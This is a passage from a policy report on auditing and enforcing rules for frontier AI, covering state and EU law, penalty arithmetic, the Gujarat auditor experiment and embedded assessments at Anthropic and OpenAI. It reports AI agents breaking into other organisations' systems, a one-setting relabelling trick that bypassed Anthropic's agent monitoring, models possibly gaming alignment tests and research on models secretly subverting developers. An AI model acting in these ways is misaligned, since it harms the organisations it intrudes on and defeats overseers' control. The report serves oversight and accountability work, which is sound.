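Annual audits can also go out of date quickly. Vietnam's AI law, which Cooley compares with the Illinois one, requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. That schedule fits the technology better, but it would be expensive for a developer that releases a major update every few weeks.

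### Auditing a company against its own promises

Illinois, like California, lets developers write the frameworks they must follow, so an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without assessing whether they were adequate. For example, two developers might release equally dangerous models, each able to give a novice some help with a biological weapon. A developer that had promised never to release such a model would fail its audit, while one that had promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations" first could pass by providing minutes of a meeting where its staff considered some.

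If companies expect this, they may make their promises vaguer. An auditor can check whether a company kept a commitment to have experts attack a safeguard for 200 hours before release, but a commitment to "robust testing" is too vague to check in the same way. Under a disclosure law, a company can gain some public credit for being specific. If it also faces an annual audit, it risks being found in breach of each specific promise.

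However, the law lists the subjects that a developer's framework must cover, and an auditor can fail a company that leaves one out. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national, international and industry best practices, so a weak framework should become harder to defend as those practices develop.

Checking whether companies keep their promises is also valuable in its own right, because an auditor with access to a company's records can tell whether staff follow its published framework, and readers of the framework cannot. Outsiders can criticise a weak threshold without seeing those records, because the framework is public. The auditor can therefore check compliance while the public judges whether the thresholds are strict enough, provided that the audit summary doesn't lead people to think the auditor has done both.

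Using developers' own frameworks as the audit standard is a serious limitation but a reasonable place to start. A state that set detailed technical criteria in 2026 might have written the wrong ones into law. Vague commitments are easier to deal with, because Illinois could require auditors to list any that are too vague to test. The list would embarrass the companies that wrote them and show legislators where they needed to set standards themselves.

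Illinois uses California's computing threshold, so both states share a gap in coverage for models below it. If a company's most capable model fell just below the threshold, an auditor could give the company a clean report that did not cover that model. A better framework would not necessarily close this gap.

### Rules for the auditors

Illinois requires audits before anyone has settled what makes a good frontier auditor, while California has started by setting rules for auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that gave lawmakers input on the measures. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that check developers. AB 1405 creates a public register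 of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

A register lets the state see who audits AI systems and could let it exclude bad auditors. Registration alone does not show competence, which is why the standards under SB 813 matter. If California interpreted "AI audit" broadly enough to cover academics and journalists who investigate bias on their own initiative, the register could also discourage them, although they have the least reason to please a company.

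Virginia has not yet decided whether to license auditors. Under HB 797, the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science will study the question and recommend legislation, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill to reach lawmakers in early 2027. Another Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to evaluate whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper.

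These states may find it harder to write standards for the tests than for the auditors, because a licence can ensure that an auditor is honest and qualified but can't make up for a lack of reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it describes reliable evaluations as "notoriously difficult" to construct, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

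### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which would have the federal government license IVOs to assess the largest developers. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines an assessment as a review of the "adequacy" of a developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring. An IVO could therefore find that a company had kept all its promises and still conclude that they were too weak, a judgment Illinois auditors have no duty to make.

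The public would learn more from an assessment of adequacy, but assessors would find it harder to justify. Two competent IVOs reviewing the same framework might disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they should usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised. Illinois has asked auditors a narrower question, which they can answer with current methods.

The July bill would also have overridden state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. This could have cancelled the Illinois audit before it began. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this part of the bill and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. In September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including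 the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It keeps the IVOs, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and would let the government block dangerous models. But it sets no binding federal safety standards, so IVOs might have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

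If a federal law passes, developers may not need two audits. The Illinois law lets a company comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated the federal standards as substantially equivalent. The agency would have to decide whether a federal opinion on a framework's adequacy can replace a check on whether the company followed it. A company can have an adequate framework and not follow it, so the agency should accept the federal assessment only if it covers both.

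Some developers will have outside auditors long before either law could require them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The companies will need to agree on what these auditors may see and publish, and those terms could become the starting point for the Illinois audits a year later.

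### Information or paperwork

A compulsory audit produces little information if nobody can tell who should have had one, and this is the main fault in Local Law 144. Its impact ratios are simple and comparable, and an applicant could learn something from them, but most employers in the 2024 study had published nothing and had no duty to explain why. New York City could fix this cheaply by requiring larger employers to declare each year whether they use an automated hiring tool and, if they consider it exempt, on what grounds. The city could then check a sample of the declarations. A missing audit report should be easier to spot in Illinois, where only a few companies are large enough to qualify and they must file a disclosure statement with the state every year.

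The auditor also needs something definite to measure or judge. New York sets no pass mark, but this does less harm than one might expect, because readers can learn something from a published ratio of 0.75 even if nobody calls it a failure. They learn almost nothing from a favorable finding that a company has "substantially complied" with a promise of robust testing. If lawmakers cannot yet say what result is good enough, they can at least require everyone to measure the same thing in the same way.

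Finally, someone with the power to act should receive the whole report. EU regulators get the complete version, and Illinois should do the same, in confidence. Developers might object that employees will be less candid with auditors if a prosecutor can read the full report, and that hackers could steal the state's copy. The state could reduce the risk of theft by reading the report on the developer's premises, under the same security rules as the auditor. The objection about candor is stronger, because auditors depend on employees to tell them about problems that the files don't show. But a developer has much less reason to fix a problem if it can remove the embarrassing finding before the state reads the report.

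## How the rules are enforced

A regulator still has to act on a damning audit report. Enforcement requires four things: a way to detect breaches, the power to obtain proof, the power to compel a change, and a penalty large enough to matter. Detection has been the main difficulty in enforcing New York City's hiring law, because officials cannot easily tell which employers use a tool that the law covers. A regulator that detects breaches well but cannot compel a change might be unable to stop the sale of a product it knows is dangerous.

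### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires, including records of adversarial testing, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must include a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

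If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the evaluators can have. They may get access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. Few outside auditors have had nearly this much access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work, so that the company is less likely to learn the test questions.

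Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. The provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

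The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for these offences at 1%. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

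According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough. Talks may fix a fault sooner than a contested investigation would, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a company has agreed to do. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

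### The first requests

Accounts differ on when the AI Office first used its new powers. The most precise, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a consistent account in an interview published two days later, saying that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

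Later dates seem to reflect when the news spread. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives 29 August, three days after the interview appeared. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. These may have been new requests, but Virkkunen described what the requests covered in much the same way in August and October.

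The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office's requests followed incidents in which the two companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face.

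Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The argument against coverage, as 虎嗅网 describes it, is that the main duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before then. A company could therefore argue that the rules do not apply to a model that escapes during internal testing. But the Commission expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. The Act more clearly covers a company's general security practices, because those practices also protect models already on sale.

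### Staff, complaints and national authorities

The AI Office has few people to do this work. It had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) covers only the evaluation unit. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes 38 additional people as part of an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

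With so few staff, the office has to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that helped organise an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible for catastrophic risks, though a smaller company could then break the rules for some time before anyone looked.

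Complaints can help the AI Office find breaches that its staff would miss. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can use the office's complaint tool, but only for AI systems that the office supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, a parent could complain to the office about a chatbot made by the company that trained its model. If a start-up had built the chatbot on another company's model, the parent would normally need to complain to a national authority. The start-up could use a separate channel to report the company that supplied the model.

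Complainants on both routes must identify themselves, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool that the Commission launched in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test or concealed a bad result.

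National authorities enforce the rules for many other AI systems, and governments have been slow to prepare these authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites the European Parliament's think tank for this figure. Governments have until December 2027 to prepare for the postponed high-risk rules on uses such as hiring, but most of the Act's bans already apply.

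### Does breaking the rules pay?

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce the frontier AI laws. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike the EU's fines, these limits do not increase with the company's size.

A simple way to compare the penalties is to multiply each fine by the chance of paying it. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could save $5 million by skipping a legally required safety test, with a 5% chance of being caught.

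| | EU maximum of 3% | State penalty of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fine if caught | $600 million | $1 million |
| Expected penalty at a 5% chance of detection | $30 million | $50,000 |
| Expected penalty if detection is certain | $600 million | $1 million |
| Chance of detection that makes skipping the test unprofitable | Above about 0.8% | None is high enough |

A company that cared only about these sums would run the test in the EU but skip it under the state law, because the state fine is smaller than the saving. Better detection would not change that decision, since the company would skip the test even if it were certain to be caught. A $3 million penalty for a repeated breach would not change it either, unless the state could prove several separate violations. If a court counted 100 violations under New York's or Illinois's limits, the total could reach $298 million.

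The EU's expected penalty is probably lower than $30 million, because 3% is a maximum and the fine must be proportionate to the breach. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would fall to $3 million and skipping the test would become profitable again. The Commission may also hesitate to fine American companies. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, produced no fines in their first year, though they showed platforms that the Commission would investigate.

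But the sum leaves out several costs that could matter more than the fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market would cost it about $333 million a month in sales, so a two-month withdrawal would cost more than the maximum fine. Bad publicity might drive away customers and staff, and people harmed by the product could sue. These costs also give companies a reason to obey state laws with small penalties, but their effect varies, since skipping a test won't hurt a company's reputation if its customers never hear about it.

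For catastrophic harms, the power to block or withdraw a model matters more than the size of any fine, because a company might be unable to pay for the damage.

### Lawsuits without an AI law

Officials and private citizens can also sue AI companies under laws that were not written for AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies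 for the whole industry.

If the allegations are true, these suits address harms that California's and New York's frontier laws leave out. A claim that a company misled its customers can cover such harms, and a court can judge the claim by comparing the company's public statements with how the product behaved. The company could reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less, but the product would then be harder to sell to parents and schools.

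Lawsuits can supply all four parts of enforcement. People who have been harmed make the harm known, courts can order a company to hand over documents, and a judgment or settlement can require payment or, as with Meta's housing advertisements, changes to the product. But cases can take years, and a private claimant usually has to show that the product caused the harm, which is difficult when, for example, a person was already severely depressed before talking to a chatbot. Private lawsuits also work poorly for near misses, because nobody can claim damages for a dangerous model that has not yet injured anyone.

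### Test reports as proof

An audit or red-team report can help a regulator or claimant prove a case. Suppose a red team tells a company that its chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, and the company then launches the chatbot unchanged and advertises it as safe for teenagers. The report shows that the fault existed and that the company knew about it, which could help prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently. An audit can add evidence about how the company decided to launch, such as a missing approval or a test nobody ran.

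The claimant would still need a measured failure rate to show that the chatbot often gives such advice, and would have to prove that the testers used the same version the injured person did.

Companies object that using test reports against them punishes those that look for faults. Suppose two companies have the same dangerous chatbot. One hires a red team, finds the fault and takes two months to fix it, during which the chatbot harms a child. The other never tests its chatbot, which also harms a child. The first company may be easier to sue because of its own report. Its lawyers might then advise it to test less, write vaguer reports, or run the tests through a law firm in the hope of keeping the results confidential.

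A legal duty to test, such as the one in Article 55, partly answers this objection, because a company that never looked for harms is then also in breach. But a company can meet a minimum testing requirement and still avoid the open-ended searches that are most likely to reveal unexpected harms. Regulators can encourage those searches by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report and repair what they find. Article 101 allows this, since the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted when it sets a fine.

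Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then document a fault, leave it in place and prevent injured people from using the document in court. It makes more sense to judge a company by what it did after finding the fault. The first company in the example should get credit for testing, but it should still have to explain why it kept the chatbot available to children for the two months the repair took.

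## Whether the assessor is independent

Test reports can hold a company to account only if the people who write them are free to record what they find. That freedom depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays, who sets the scope of the work and who controls publication.

A company can influence its own assessment in any of four ways. If it chooses the assessor, it can pick one with a reputation for leniency. If it pays the assessor, it can threaten to take its next contract elsewhere. If it sets the scope, it can exclude the model that worries its own staff. If it controls publication, it can withhold the findings from the public.

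An assessor can be independent in one way and dependent in another. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developers they audit but lets each developer choose its auditor. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is examining OpenAI's safety tests, takes no payment from the company. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant the lab's requests for more access.

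### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether these arrangements affect auditors' honesty comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire certified private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

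Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

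Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests the auditors made them up, because honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of it.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The false reports therefore depended more on the auditors' incentives than on their character or training.

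The plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move the median plant under the old system to the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which also faced the greatest risk from accurate readings because the regulator could order a plant to close, made the largest cuts.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

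### What carries over to AI

Pooled payment would be the easiest feature to copy. A government could charge frontier developers a levy and pay their auditors from it, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing a client. The levy would have to be compulsory because, with so few developers, the pool might fail if one withdrew.

Random assignment is harder for frontier models than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could take the same measurements. Only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and they specialise. A random draw might send experts on biological weapons to examine a company's software monitoring. A public body could instead choose a suitable assessor for each job. Random assignment could work for hiring tools much as it did in Gujarat, because many employers use these tools and auditors assess them with a simple calculation.

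Back-checks suit AI well when the auditor has measured something. A second team can repeat a test of how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, using exactly the same version of the model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Even a modest number of back-checks makes cheating risky. If checkers repeat a random fifth of an auditor's readings, and the auditor has falsified ten, they have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones.

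Many conclusions about frontier models are judgements, such as the claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. If a second team disagrees, nobody knows which team is right, so nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy. Auditing games could partly solve this problem, because their organisers know which faults an auditor should find.

### Anthropic and METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has worked for Anthropic under two sets of terms, the older of which let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could also redact any part of their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a company can benefit from a veto without using it, because reviewers may soften criticism they expect the company to block.

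Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

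Anthropic can require redactions that remove a great deal from an assessor's report, although it has described them as narrow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

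Redactions mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In March, METR (2026) had said that an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work contained several weak supporting claims. Anthropic evidently tolerates some criticism, but neither review shows how it would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

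In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

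This last objection seems the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, and Goodfire is analysing the models' internal activity during training.

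| Arrangement | Can the company veto the report? | What can it remove or restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | Yes | Any part of the report |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | No | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, and claims based on conversations with staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
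| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay may give the company time to fix a flaw, but if the report comes out after the model's release, customers cannot use it to decide whether to adopt the model.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

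Transluce faces a broader restriction. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They cannot publish anything about their results on that model, even harmless details, so the public will learn least about the models it cannot test for itself.

The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, and 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) reports that the committee can also read the other assessors' unredacted reports. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The arrangement stops managers from hiding bad findings from the people who oversee them but keeps the decision within OpenAI.

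OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, which a rule about fees would not cover.

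### The OpenAI dismissals

Assessors inside a company learn a lot by talking to its staff, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made those conversations harder. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

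OpenAI maintains that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny mishandling information. In an open letter on 8 October, they wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) describes a stronger accusation, that OpenAI fired the three for warning about the dangers of AI.

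These statements do not settle the dispute, but it could affect assessors whoever is right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that staff know things that nobody has written down, and that they may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where assessors cannot see them. An employee who has followed the dispute may not know which conversations are safe. Apollo's terms could add to the worry, because asking OpenAI to confirm an employee's remark might reveal who made it.

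A company could reduce employees' fear of talking to assessors by telling them in writing what they may discuss and by letting them speak in confidence. It could still punish employees who passed secrets to a competitor.

### Government assessors

No developer chooses or pays the UK AI Security Institute. But Britain has no dedicated AI law that obliges companies to give the institute access, so it needs their cooperation to examine more than their public products. Ministers also influence its scope. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Government priorities can therefore lead an assessor to neglect a harm even when it is independent of the companies.

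The EU's AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill, because it can choose its own experts and fine a provider that refuses them access.

### Independence, access and expertise

An assessor with independence, expertise and good access is hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or know people who do. Accounting firms have fewer such ties but less expertise, and researchers who work without a company's permission lack access.

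METR's first embedded assessment shows how access and expertise help an assessor find flaws. In March 2026, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting to relabel an agent's activity bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR noted that some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

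METR's social ties do little to weaken that finding, because Anthropic's engineers could check the flaw themselves. The ties matter much more when METR reports that a risk is low, since outsiders have to rely on its judgement. A company looking for faults can therefore reasonably hire the most expert people it can find, even if they are its friends, but it needs assessors with fewer ties if it wants the public to accept a reassuring conclusion.

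The trade-off also exists partly because developers are allowed to control access. If the law gave assessors a right of access, they would not need a friendly relationship with the company to get it.

### Remedies for conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want new ways of paying auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These periods prevent an auditor from reviewing a company while hoping to join it the next month, but they also keep some of the few qualified people from work they could do well.

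Charnock and colleagues focus on publication. They would give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the assessors, who would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. As the practice matures, they would also take these concerns to the government if nobody else acted. These terms would improve on an annual report, but readers would still have to take some conclusions on trust.

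Accreditation can keep out unqualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest several levels of certification, with endorsements for particular specialities. California has voted for a register of AI auditors and for work on standards. But certification doesn't necessarily give qualified auditors a reason to be honest. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and many of them still reported false readings.

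For this reason, Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. It could also back-check auditors by repeating a sample of their tests. Without access to the same models and confidential records as the auditors, it could only check whether their paperwork was in order.

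### Professionalising too early

The strongest objection to creating an auditing profession now is that nobody has settled what the auditors should do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to game the test.

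If a government licensed auditors under these conditions, it might require them to learn methods that later prove useless. Established firms would then have a reason to defend those methods, and researchers with better ones might struggle to get a licence. Confidentiality makes the problem worse because other scientists cannot help resolve uncertainty about evidence they cannot see. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

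Anthropic replies that it cannot publish everything, because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to have confidential assessors review the details of a model's weaknesses. It is a less convincing reason to withhold evidence that mainly shows how risky a model is, even if rivals would also find that evidence useful.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to begin assessments before the methods are settled. Developers would make specific safety claims, and assessors would try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. If assessors could do neither, researchers would learn which claims they still cannot test. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' controls.

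Governments could set rules on independence before this research is done. Pooled payment, disclosure of conflicts and a right to publish would help whatever method an auditor used. Governments could also introduce licences one task at a time. It would make sense to start now with tasks such as calculating a hiring tool's impact ratios. Licences to judge whether a model might seize control would have to wait, because nobody yet knows how to test that skill.

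## When several checks protect better than one

Even an assessor who is free of a company's influence will miss some faults, so companies and governments often use several checks together. The case for doing this has three premises:

1. Every check misses some faults.
2. Different checks miss different faults.
3. A fault causes harm only if it gets past all the checks.

If these conditions hold, each extra check should reduce the harm that reaches people. Engineers call layering checks in this way defence in depth. The nuclear power industry is its most prominent user, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). Reactor designers try to keep the layers independent so that a single cause cannot defeat several at once. When one does, such as a flood that disables both a pump and its backup, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

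The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes by the people doing the work. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as running a hospital ward with too few staff, and can lie dormant for years. One such decision can open holes in several slices. For example, an AI company that cuts its safety budget may weaken its testing, monitoring and response to incidents.

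Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a Swiss cheese diagram in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each fail to stop some infections but work well together. Their layers include measures outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack. They expect layering to help less with broad social effects, such as job losses. They describe the layers as "independent safeguards", which assumes that different checks miss different faults.

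### What overlap costs

Two checks are independent if one missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other will miss it too. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that people recommend layers but seldom calculate what each one is worth.

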